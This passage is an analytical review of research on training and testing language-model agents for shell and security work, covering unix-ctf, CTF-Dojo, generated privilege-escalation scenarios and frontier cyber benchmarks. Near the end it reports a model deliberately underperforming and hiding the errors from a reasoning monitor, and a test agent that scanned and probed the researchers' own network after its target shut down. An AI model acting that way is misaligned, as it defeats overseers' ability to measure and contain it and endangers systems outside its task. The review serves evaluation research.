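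$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{25}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{25} \approx 0.11$$

A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. That is some evidence of a real improvement, but it does not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance. The 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to +19 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of nine points would require about 235 puzzles, with each model attempting each puzzle once.

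Bradway and colleagues emphasise that training "redistributes" which puzzles the model solves. Some gains and losses would appear even without training, because a model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation between attempts is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

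A simple example shows how far this could go. Suppose the untrained model had a 50% chance of solving each of 46 puzzles and no chance on the other 54. Two runs of that same model would on average produce these results:

| | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model run twice (expected) | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 65.5 |
| Warm-started compared with untrained | 12 | 11 | 11 | 66 |

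The match is almost exact, so the warm-started model's redistribution could in principle be entirely random. The example is extreme, since real puzzles vary in difficulty, but other models' results also vary widely between attempts. In tests by Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles with one attempt each and 43 with up to ten. Running the untrained Qwen3-8B several times would show how many gains and losses occur without training. Averaging several runs of each model would also make the comparison more precise.

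The agent program, which connects the model to the puzzles, may affect the score more than training does. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 41.8% of 91 InterCode-CTF puzzles, using an agent program that allowed 40 turns and had extra tools for debugging and connecting to remote servers. In the unix-ctf test, the untrained model would have scored only 25.3% on those 91 puzzles even if it had failed all nine of the others. The gap of at least 16 points is larger than the nine points gained by training.

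Qwen3-8B could therefore already solve many of these puzzles under better conditions. The direct model may have improved partly by learning to submit its answer within a short turn limit. Turtayev and colleagues raised their turn limit after finding that agents often had the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

### The gain in forensics

The direct model's largest gain was in forensics, where it solved 6 of 15 puzzles and the untrained model solved 1. Bradway and colleagues call this their most direct evidence of transfer to an outside benchmark, because careful searches of files and unusual data formats help solve forensics puzzles.

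In forensics, the model gained five puzzles and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is already above the usual 0.05 threshold. Forensics also had the largest gain of six categories, and comparing more categories makes it more likely that one will show a large gain by chance. A standard, cautious correction multiplies the p-value by six, which gives 0.375.

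The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out forensics before seeing the results. They give a reasonable argument for why forensics should benefit, but they do not report having predicted it.

The warm-started model's results also weaken the case that learning to find hidden flags improved forensics. That model solved far more of the held-out unix-ctf tasks than the direct model did, but gained only one forensics puzzle overall. If learning to find flags had helped, the warm-started model should have improved on forensics at least as much as the direct model did.

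### Why the two trained models changed places

The warm-started model scored 16 points higher than the direct model on the holdout but nine points lower on InterCode-CTF. Each model was trained only once, so the InterCode-CTF difference may be noise. If the supervised examples included held-out techniques, that would have inflated the warm-started model's lead on the holdout.

A real reversal is still plausible. The warm-started model had imitated successful searches for flags hidden in a Linux system. Many picoCTF puzzles instead require analysing a supplied file, so a routine that works well on unix-ctf may be a poor way to start them.

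The model may also have learned to stop too soon. Bradway and colleagues report that its average training reward peaked at +27.0, with roughly 2.4 flags per rollout. Those flags would be worth 36 points, so turns and wrong answers took away about nine. The average rollout therefore used no more than about half of the 18 turns. Stopping early reduces the points lost in training, but it could make the model miss answers on puzzles that need a longer investigation.

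The direct model's average reward never rose above +1.45, although its success on the holdout more than doubled. This may be partly because the rotating pool removed the techniques the model solved most often. The reward also combines flags with turns, so very different behaviour can earn similar rewards. An average of 1.3 flags in 18 turns gives +1.5, as does an average of 0.5 flags in six turns.

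The researchers advise others to monitor outside benchmarks during training instead of relying on the reward. This is sensible, but a benchmark that guides training decisions can no longer serve as an independent test of the final model.

### InterCode-Bash

The third test, InterCode-Bash, should have been the most relevant to everyday shell work. Its tasks ask either for information, such as the number of files in a directory, or for a change, such as moving a folder. Bradway and colleagues used 60 of the 200 tasks. *InterCode* defines the score for each task as

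$$R = 0.34s + 0.33d + 0.33c$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the agent's last output resembles the reference output. The value of $d$ is 1 if the agent changed exactly the right files, and falls towards 0 as it misses files or changes unnecessary ones. Of the changes that both the agent and the reference solution made, $c$ is the share that the agent got right, or 1 if there are no such changes.

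In the unix-ctf tests, $s$ was zero on every task for every model. The highest possible score was therefore 0.66, and no model could reach the strict pass mark of 0.8:

| Model | Scored at least 0.5 | Scored at least 0.8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.536 |
| Direct | 52 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.581 |
| Warm-started | 42 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0.469 |

The lower pass mark is no more useful. If a task requires only an answer to a question and no file changes, an agent that does nothing gets full marks for $d$ and $c$ and scores 0.66. The averages are also close to what the models would get by scoring 0.66 on every task in the first column and zero on the rest. They mainly show how often the models left the right files alone or changed them correctly.

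A fault in the test program is the most likely reason for the zeros. Language models from 2023 fully solved between 10% and 45% of these 60 tasks, which required an exact match with the reference. If the unix-ctf program compared the reference with an empty final message instead of the output of the agent's last command, $s$ would always be zero. Bradway and colleagues report the zeros but do not explain them. Until someone finds the cause, these results cannot show whether training on unix-ctf improves ordinary shell work.

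### Is Unix competence a separate skill?

Training on Unix tasks and improving on Unix tasks does not show that Unix competence is separate from programming. The same improvement could come from a general ability that helps with both. A proper test would train one copy of a model on Unix tasks and another on programming tasks, with the same agent program and the same number of rollouts, and then test both copies on both kinds of task. The unix-ctf experiments fill only one of the four places in this design:

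| Training | Held-out Unix tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unix tasks (direct model) | 11.6% → 27.6% | Not tested |
| Programming tasks | Not tested | Not tested |

If the training taught separate skills, each copy would improve a lot on tests that match its training and only a little on others. If both copies improved about equally on everything, the training would have taught something more general. The researchers would also need several training runs of each copy, because one lucky run could look like a difference between them.

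Experiments with other generators give some reason to expect general gains. When Yao and colleagues trained a model only on debugging and system tasks, it also became much better at data tasks. After Ivison and colleagues trained a model on terminal tasks, its score in a mathematics competition rose. An improvement after terminal training is therefore weak evidence for a distinct Unix skill, though these results don't rule one out.

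The changes on InterCode-CTF don't clearly show a gain in Unix skill either. In the main text, Bradway and colleagues say the gains were concentrated in puzzles close to Unix competence. But in an appendix they describe the puzzles newly solved after training as "programming-style" and the ones no longer solved as simple. The newly solved puzzles include taking apart several related programs and solving a chain of ciphers. One of the lost puzzles is a Caesar cipher, even though the unix-ctf library includes a technique based on that cipher. If the appendix's description is right, training improved at least some of the work that the researchers wanted to distinguish from Unix competence.

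unix-ctf can teach an 8B model to find more flags, including flags hidden in ways it hasn't practised. That would also happen if the model had simply learned to search more widely, decode suspicious text and submit answers before its turns ran out. A control experiment could separate these explanations. The researchers could train another copy of Qwen3-8B in the same containers, with the same reward, but hide every flag as encoded text in an ordinary file. If that copy did just as well on the 15 held-out techniques, the improvement would have little to do with knowledge of Unix.

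## CTF-Dojo and generated security scenarios: shell environments built for security training

unix-ctf borrows its format from security competitions, but its agents mostly search for something hidden and don't have to break into anything. Two other projects train small models on real security problems in Linux containers. CTF-Dojo, from Zhuo and colleagues, packages 658 existing competition challenges so that agents can attempt them. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, generate insecure Linux systems of their own. Their model has only four billion parameters, yet it matched Claude Opus 4.7 on every kind of weakness it had practised. It usually failed on the one kind that they had deliberately kept out of training.

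### Packaging old challenges

Researchers at Arizona State University built pwn.college, a platform for teaching computer security. Its CTF Archive holds challenges from past competitions, some dating back to 2011. An old challenge may need particular libraries or a running network service, and experts used to spend weeks setting up such systems by hand.

Zhuo and colleagues automated this work with a pipeline called CTF-Forge. For each challenge, a language model writes a container definition, a file that starts any services the challenge needs, and a structured description. Each environment takes minutes to build, and 650 of the 658 were stable and reproducible.

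CTF-Forge repackages puzzles that people devised, and its model supplies only the system around them. Terminal-Task-Gen does almost the opposite, since its model invents the problem and people supply the images. Using existing puzzles lets CTF-Forge avoid the errors that arise when a model has to invent both a problem and its answer. But running it again doesn't add to the collection's 658 challenges, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge this fixed size as a limitation.

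An existing challenge can be varied by changing its flag, port numbers and file paths, or by adding distracting code. With four attempts at each challenge, the open model Qwen3-Coder solved 211 of the varied challenges at least once, compared with 169 of the originals. DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 compared with 156. The paper's explanation is that variety prevents overfitting, but neither model was learning during this test, so neither could overfit. Different starting conditions may have led the models to try different approaches on repeated attempts. That would fit with the gap widening with more attempts, but it doesn't explain why the varied challenges were also easier with only one attempt.

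A model may remember how to solve a public challenge even if the flag has been changed. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a comparison with live competitions in which removing 71 cases of memorisation lowered the average success rate by 29 percentage points.

### Training on 486 transcripts

The researchers collected training data by having Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 attempt the challenges, which produced 1,006 successful transcripts. They then removed duplicates and limited the number from any one challenge, leaving 486 transcripts from 274 challenges. The models solved many of these challenges only once in twelve attempts, and the other 384 challenges contributed no transcripts.

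The researchers gave six models an edited write-up of the solution as a hint where they had one, and the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. They call this a 7.4% increase, but it is a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of all 658 challenges solved. Relative to the original 168, the increase is 29%.

Three Qwen3 models then learned to imitate the 486 transcripts. The table shows their success rates before and after:

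| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 53.8% | 0.8% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 14.2% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.0% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 18.6% → 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 20.3% → 31.9% |

The best model averaged 31.9%, but its reported gain differs between versions of the paper. In their conference abstract, Zhuo and colleagues give a maximum gain of 11.6 points. The abstract of their latest version, from November 2026, gives 9.9, which is the figure to use. This gain appears to be measured from 22.0%, the untrained model's score in an experiment on the amount of training data. The main results, shown in the table, still use a baseline of 20.3%, which implies the larger gain.

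More than half of the additional puzzles the 32B model solved came from InterCode-CTF, the set for high-school students. The model solved seven of the 40 Cybench challenges, up from two, and still failed about nine in ten on NYU CTF Bench.

The 32B model scored higher on average than either of its teachers, DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%), which is possible because it was trained only on their successful attempts. On Cybench, though, DeepSeek-V3 scored 27.5%, ten points more than the 32B model. Zhuo and colleagues also compare the 32B model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 37.2% but dates from 2024 and is far behind the current frontier.

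Scores rose almost linearly as the researchers added transcripts and had not levelled off at 486, which suggests that more tasks would help. But the same team's earlier project, Cyber-Zero, used 9,464 transcripts simulated without running any environment, and its 32B model averaged only 33.4%. Either the gains flatten soon after 486 transcripts, or a transcript from a real container improves a model much more than a simulated one.

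Little of this training concerned Unix. Of the 274 solved challenges, 141 were in cryptography and only 17 in forensics. The gains are therefore better evidence of skill at solving puzzles with code than of knowledge of the operating system.

### A shell course in 108 steps

People who learn the shell on pwn.college begin much lower. Shoshitaishvili, Doupé and Nelson (2026), in *The Linux Luminarium*, describe a free beginners' course on the platform with 108 challenges, each of which teaches one "micro-concept" and ends with a flag. pwn.college's *Linux Luminarium* page lists 15 modules, which fall into these groups:

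| Subject | Challenges |
|---|---|
| First commands and file paths | 12 |
| Common commands and documentation | 20 |
| File-name patterns, pipes, variables and chained commands | 34 |
| Data manipulation | 5 |
| Processes and jobs | 9 |
| Permissions and users | 12 |
| How the shell finds programs | 5 |
| Security exercises and deliberate damage | 11 |

Nine of the challenges are about paths, the addresses of files and directories. The pwn.college course outline has separate steps for absolute paths, changing directory, and relative paths with and without an explicit starting point. Pi and colleagues list managing file permissions as one primitive skill, while the Luminarium has a module of eight challenges on it. Much of the course would not count as Unix competence under the unix-ctf rubric, which excludes ordinary permissions and everyday text tools.

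The course can check how a learner solves a step as well as whether the answer is right. Its software inspects each line the learner types, so a challenge about absolute paths can reject a relative one. The course also includes help for specific mistakes. For example, a beginner who tries to read `/FLAG` instead of `/flag` finds a file explaining that Linux file names are case-sensitive.

In unix-ctf, recording the agent's commands and rewarding only the intended method would stop the base64 shortcut from earning a reward, but it might also penalise good solutions the designer had not thought of.

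By July 2025, 15,394 people had solved 697,553 Luminarium challenges, an average of about 45 each. The evidence that the challenges taught them anything comes mostly from surveys. Among learners outside the university, the median improvement in self-rated comfort with different parts of Linux ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. These learners gave both their "before" and "after" ratings after using the course, which the researchers acknowledge may exaggerate the improvement. University students still reported gaps that were hard to bridge when they reached pipes, file-name patterns and symbolic links, and said they had too much practice with permissions.

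Such small steps might not help much in training an 8B model, because reinforcement learning with GRPO gets no signal from a step the model always completes. They could be more useful for diagnosis. When an agent misses a flag in an extended attribute, the score doesn't show whether the agent never thought of attributes or used the wrong command to read them. A series of smaller tasks could distinguish these causes.

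### Generating insecure systems

Near the end of the Luminarium, learners see how careless permissions can let one user take over another's account. Normann and colleagues train agents on a related problem, Linux privilege escalation. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account and must gain root (administrator) access by exploiting a mistake in the system's configuration. The verifier checks for actual root access, so a false claim of success receives no reward.

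The researchers wrote ten generators, each for one family of well-known mistakes. A seed determines the details:

| Kind of mistake | Generators | Examples of what varies |
|---|---|---|
| A program has more privileges than it should | 3 | The program |
| A password is exposed, reused or weak | 4 | The password and the file that contains it |
| A scheduled job is insecure | 2 | The names of jobs, scripts and directories |
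| A login key also works for root | 1 | The name of the key |

Unlike CTF-Forge, these generators can produce new systems for as long as training needs them, but only with ten kinds of mistake.

The test used 12 fixed scenarios from a benchmark that Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) introduced in *LLMs as Hackers*. Ten scenarios belong to families that the generators cover. For these, Normann and colleagues removed the benchmark's own programs, passwords, file names and job names from the lists that the generators draw on. An eleventh has no close counterpart in training. The twelfth concerns access to Docker, and the researchers withheld its whole family from training.

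The researchers also selected the final model using separate generated systems, so the benchmark did not influence that choice. This separation is cleaner than in unix-ctf, where the warm-started model may have seen solutions to held-out techniques. Even so, most of the benchmark's scenarios test whether the model can handle new details of a familiar mistake, and only the Docker scenario tests a family the researchers deliberately withheld.

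### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

The model, Qwen3 4B, first learned to imitate transcripts from a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. A copy trained on 2,000 transcripts in which DeepSeek knew the solution solved 65.2% of new generated systems, compared with 73.2% for a copy trained on 2,000 in which DeepSeek had to find it. Both sets included DeepSeek's full reasoning. The researchers suggest that the smaller model benefits from seeing DeepSeek explore and recover from errors.

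This qualifies CTF-Dojo's result on hints. Hints produce more successful transcripts, but a student may learn less from each one. Normann and colleagues gave every student the same number of transcripts, so their experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

Normann and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. Their reward adds at most 0.1 for finishing quickly and subtracts 0.05 for invalid tool calls, so any success scores higher than any failure, which is not true of the unix-ctf reward. They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate small differences in speed.

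The model overfitted despite a steady supply of new instances, probably because they all came from the same ten families. The researchers tried four versions of the reward. Under each one, the model's success on new generated systems peaked within 400 training steps and then fell, while its success on the training systems stayed high.

A bonus for using fewer rounds seemed to make the problem worse. (A round is one reply from the model, which may include several commands.) By step 1,000, success had fallen from 90% to 75% with the bonus and from 88% to 83% without it. Agents with the bonus often tried familiar exploits in the first round, before seeing any evidence that those would work. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so the eight-point difference at the end could be due to chance, but the same difference appeared when the researchers added the bonus to another version of the reward.

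The selected model came from step 300. If each step used 80 attempts, as the training settings suggest, the model had made about 24,000 attempts by then, or 2,400 per family. In unix-ctf, each technique appeared in fewer than 150 attempts on average. The much higher success rate in this study may therefore partly reflect more practice on fewer skills.

### Results on the twelve scenarios

Each model made ten attempts at each scenario, 120 in total, and every attempt started in a new container. An attempt could last 60 rounds, but the main measure was success within 20, the limit in training. The cost per success includes the cost of failed attempts:

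| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.0041 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $0.0027 |
| Qwen3 4B after both stages | 93.3% | $0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | $0.0047 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement. The larger Qwen3 14B scored only 51.7%, so size alone does not explain the untrained model's low score. The gain also held in a later check with three differently worded prompts, where the untrained model scored between 21.7% and 42.1% and the fully trained model scored between 88.3% and 91.7%.

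The limit on rounds affects the comparison with larger models. Within five rounds, the trained 4B model succeeded in 78.3% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 66.7%. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 52.5% at 20 rounds to 92.5% at 60, so it could usually solve the problems but needed more rounds. The 4B model had been trained specifically to finish within 20.

Opus 4.7 solved every scenario, so the benchmark is too easy to show how far ahead the strongest models are. A professional tester reportedly solved about 75% of the scenarios, but spent roughly five minutes on each and had internet access, so the conditions were quite different.

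The trained model cost about one eighty-third as much per success as Opus 4.7, so the savings would cover the $121 spent on its two training stages after about 700 successes. Its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was more reliable and cost only 2.2 times as much per success as the trained model, so breaking even against it would take roughly 47,000 successes. The $121 excludes the cost of collecting the transcripts and running all the experiments that led to the final settings.

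The stronger argument for the small model is that it runs on one consumer graphics card, so an organisation can keep sensitive data on its own machines. The teacher's weights take about 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of the card in the study.

### The scenario it had not practised

The trained model scored 93.3% overall, succeeding in all ten attempts at each of eleven scenarios but in only two of ten at the Docker scenario. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one scenario. Ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and two successes with anything from about 6% to 51%.

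The average also depends on how many unfamiliar scenarios the benchmark contains. If six of the twelve had come from withheld families and the model had solved each 20% of the time, it would have scored 60%. This is only an illustration, because results from one withheld family don't show how the model would do on others. The trained model always solved the scenario with no close counterpart in training, but so did the untrained model.

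In every failed attempt at the Docker scenario, the model identified the relevant weakness but could not fully exploit it, and it kept repeating actions that had not worked. Gemma 4 31B solved the same scenario in all ten attempts without any of this training. Normann and colleagues conclude that success here depends strongly on what a model learned before the security training. Training made up for a large difference in model size on the ten practised families, but it could not replace knowledge missing from both the generators and the small model's earlier training.

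Every system in the benchmark has a weakness, so the results also don't show whether the agent would recognise a secure system. A security team would need to know that, because an agent that always expects a weakness may report one that isn't there.

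## What shell skill means for cyber evaluations

The privilege-escalation scenarios test both whether an agent knows about a weakness and whether it can handle a Linux system well enough to exploit it. Most security tests also combine these two abilities. Developers use the results to decide how closely to guard a model, so it matters which ability a score reflects.

### The same commands on both sides

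Attackers and defenders often run the same shell commands, so researchers call knowledge of them dual-use. An investigator who suspects a break-in reads the logs for unfamiliar logins, looks for accounts nobody remembers creating, and checks scheduled jobs for anything the intruder left behind. An intruder with an ordinary account reads many of the same files, looking for a password in a configuration file or a job that runs with administrator rights. A transcript in which an agent prints `/etc/passwd` is therefore poor evidence of whether it is attacking the system or defending it.

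Some attacks also use shell knowledge. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark in which an agent attacks ten deliberately insecure virtual machines. One machine hides information with invisible characters, and another requires ROT13. Both techniques also appear in unix-ctf. On a third machine, an agent can gain administrator access by injecting a command into Bash arithmetic. Most of the machines also require an attack on a website, which unix-ctf doesn't teach.

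### One score for two abilities

An agent can fail a security task because it mishandles the shell, in which case the score understates its security knowledge. A later version can then score higher only because it uses the shell better. Suppose that success requires both shell skill and security knowledge, and that the two are independent. Four models would then get these scores on the same security test:

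| | Handles the shell work in 50% of tasks | Handles the shell work in 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the attack in 40% of tasks | 20% | 36% |
| Knows the attack in 80% of tasks | 40% | 72% |

In the top row, better shell use raises the score from 20% to 36% without any new security knowledge. The model that scores 40% knows more about security than the one that scores 36%, but is worse at using the shell. Better tools could raise its score to 72% but would barely help the other model, so it deserves more caution even though their current scores are similar.

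A separate shell test would tell them apart. It would use the same agent program and similar commands, but with harmless tasks such as finding a file or restarting a service. If one model scored 90% on this test and the other 50%, dividing each model's security score by its shell score would recover the 40% and 80% in the table.

Real results would be less tidy, because a long attack requires many shell steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, completes ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. A more direct experiment would run each security task twice, the second time with a skilled operator who carries out the agent's plain-English requests but contributes no ideas. Any improvement would show how much weak shell skill had limited the agent.

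unix-ctf would be a doubtful choice for the shell test because finding hidden data is already close to security work. For the same reason, the direct model's gain in forensics, if it is real, could reflect either better searching or more knowledge of forensics.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues reviewed agents' attempts by hand and concluded that basic tool use and knowledge of security utilities were not the main bottlenecks. Agents more often failed to combine what they had found or to abandon a plan that wasn't working. But some agents also forgot that files and settings persist between commands, and so repeated work. That is partly a failure to use the shell well, even though the agents knew the individual commands.

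Cyber scores can also rise without specific cyber training. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model not trained specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its cyber skill to general improvement. Shell skill could be part of that improvement, but a cyber benchmark alone can't measure how large a part.

A model that scores well on shell tasks but poorly on security tasks doesn't necessarily lack security knowledge, because it may have refused the security tasks or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told the model to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The test shows that the model can hide deliberate errors when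 instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted.

Safeguards can also distort the shell test. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic attributes the loss to cyber safeguards. Paddo says the affected tasks had nothing to do with security. A comparison of shell skill and security skill should therefore use the same safeguards for both tests, and preferably none.

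### How developers test the strongest models

Capture-the-flag competitions no longer reveal much about the best models. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in November that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of that year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications. Both were saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to separate models.

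Saturated benchmarks can mislead people about how capable a new model is. Epoch AI found that the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to their ceilings, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at attacking software. Anthropic had the same problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public benchmark of this skill was hard enough. Two that were, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out soon afterward.

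Most of the newer tests ask for an exploit, a working attack that takes advantage of a software flaw. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI and from the security company Irregular, which tested both models:

| Test | What the agent must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
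| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and devices that have no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a compiled program behaves (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research | Find and exploit a flaw in a limited task | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: network attack | Attack a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
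| Atomic: evasion | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

The first three tests separate the two models clearly and leave room for higher scores. SRE-Bench also separates them, but a stronger model could hardly score higher. The evasion tasks leave plenty of room for higher scores but don't separate the models at all, perhaps because Astra improved at other things.

Cyber evaluations still use flags, though they no longer use the old puzzles. Sandbox Bench has 22 capture-the-flag-style challenges, and all but one require the agent to exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. ExploitGym has 869 challenges based on known flaws, and the agent proves success by retrieving a newly generated flag from the target. A judge model must also confirm that the agent used the intended flaw, a check that unix-ctf lacks.

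ExploitBench became too easy within months. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra scored 100% even with the least reasoning that OpenAI tested. Part of that score probably came from memory. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded far more often than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days.

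In addition to the automated tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser build it had used lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

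OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can develop zero-day exploits for many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved about the best-defended systems, since Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests. The findings may differ because the tests used different targets and different amounts of effort. OpenAI's test allowed up to 64 subagents and ran for more than a day.

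Anthropic uses many of the same tests. It reports results for Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 later did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in its system card.

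Weak shell skills probably explain few of the failures of models such as GPT-6 Astra on cyber evaluations. Astra scored over 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and it can build and debug a browser exploit from the command line. A separate shell test would be more informative for small models such as Qwen3-8B, whose score on the same shell puzzles can change greatly with a different agent program.

### Partial credit

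Pass/fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that never found the target's website and to one that was a single step from administrator access. DeepRed therefore divides each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or getting a first shell, and scores an agent by the share it completes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the checkpoints from published solutions.

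The researchers tested ten models, with three attempts at each challenge and a limit of 60 steps per attempt. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the weakest, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had obtained the final flag on any of the ten machines, so pass/fail scoring would have shown no difference between those agents. The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so the results describe affordable models from before April 2026, not frontier models.

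Grading an attempt by hand took experienced raters up to an hour, so the researchers automated it. One language model summarises the log, and another decides which checkpoints the agent reached. To check the result, they compared it with human ratings of 60 attempts, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of checkpoints on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each rater passed 20% of checkpoints at random, they would agree on 68% (0.2² + 0.8²). A kappa of 0.72 would then mean they agreed on about 91%.

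The best pair of summariser and judge models reached an agreement of 0.72 with the human raters, close to the 0.78 that the humans reached with one another. The researchers chose that pair from twelve combinations using the same human ratings, so the figure may be slightly high. Agreement depended heavily on the summariser. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, every judge agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict.

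A checkpoint score can still overstate or understate an agent's security skill. DeepRed gives every checkpoint equal weight, so an agent can earn credit for routine scanning without being close to a successful attack. The checkpoints also form a fixed sequence, so an agent that gets stuck on an early shell problem is never tested on the later steps. Starting some attempts from a later checkpoint would help. Labelling each checkpoint as mainly shell work or mainly security work would also provide some of the information that a separate shell test would.

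ExploitBench gives partial credit for 16 stages of control over the target, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. An agent makes five attempts at each flaw and gets credit for every stage it reaches in any of them. If one attempt reaches four stages and another reaches three different ones, the score is 7/16, or 44%, although no single attempt reached more than four. Running arbitrary code in any attempt earns the full 16. ExploitGym gives no partial credit, so it measures how often an agent completes an attack but not how close its failed attempts came.

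### Difficult targets and difficult exploits

Irregular groups the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expects them to be, but the results don't follow that order:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. There are only 226 challenges in total, so some of this may be chance. It may also be because a single difficulty rating covers both how well the target is defended and how much skill the exploit requires.

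Two of Irregular's cases illustrate the difference. In one, Astra exploited a memory error in a browser's JavaScript engine, which is technically demanding, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. In the other, Astra targeted an up-to-date phone with its normal protections and found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. The phone was better defended, but exploiting the flaw may have taken less technical skill once Astra had found it.

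Rating the target and the exploit separately would make such results easier to interpret. An agent that succeeds only against weakened targets mainly endangers poorly protected systems, however sophisticated its exploits. One that gets past strong defences with simple exploits could threaten well-maintained systems too. Evaluators could measure the difference as the experts did in OpenAI's browser test, where they kept the task the same and moved Astra from a less protected build to the official release.

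Neither rating fully covers another skill, finding flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model could be more useful to a defender than to an attacker, because a defender often needs only to find and repair the flaw.

### Keeping the tests contained

An agent skilled enough to be worth testing may also attack systems outside the test. During one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down but the agent kept working. It scanned the local network from Al-Kaswan and colleagues' computer and began probing other systems before the researchers stopped it. They had used full virtual machines for better isolation, but the program controlling the agent ran outside them.

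Developers have had similar concerns. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it now assesses catastrophic alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used keeps the agent offline and prevents it from installing software, partly to make escape harder.

### Why the unix-ctf library is private

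Bradway and colleagues withheld their 441 pairs of scripts. They argue that each technique teaches an agent to recover something hidden on a Unix system, a skill useful both to agents that attack systems and to defenders who train against them. They write that publishing the scripts would "lower the barrier to equivalent offensive training corpora". They say an offensive-security training pipeline already uses the library, but they don't identify the pipeline or report what its agents learned.

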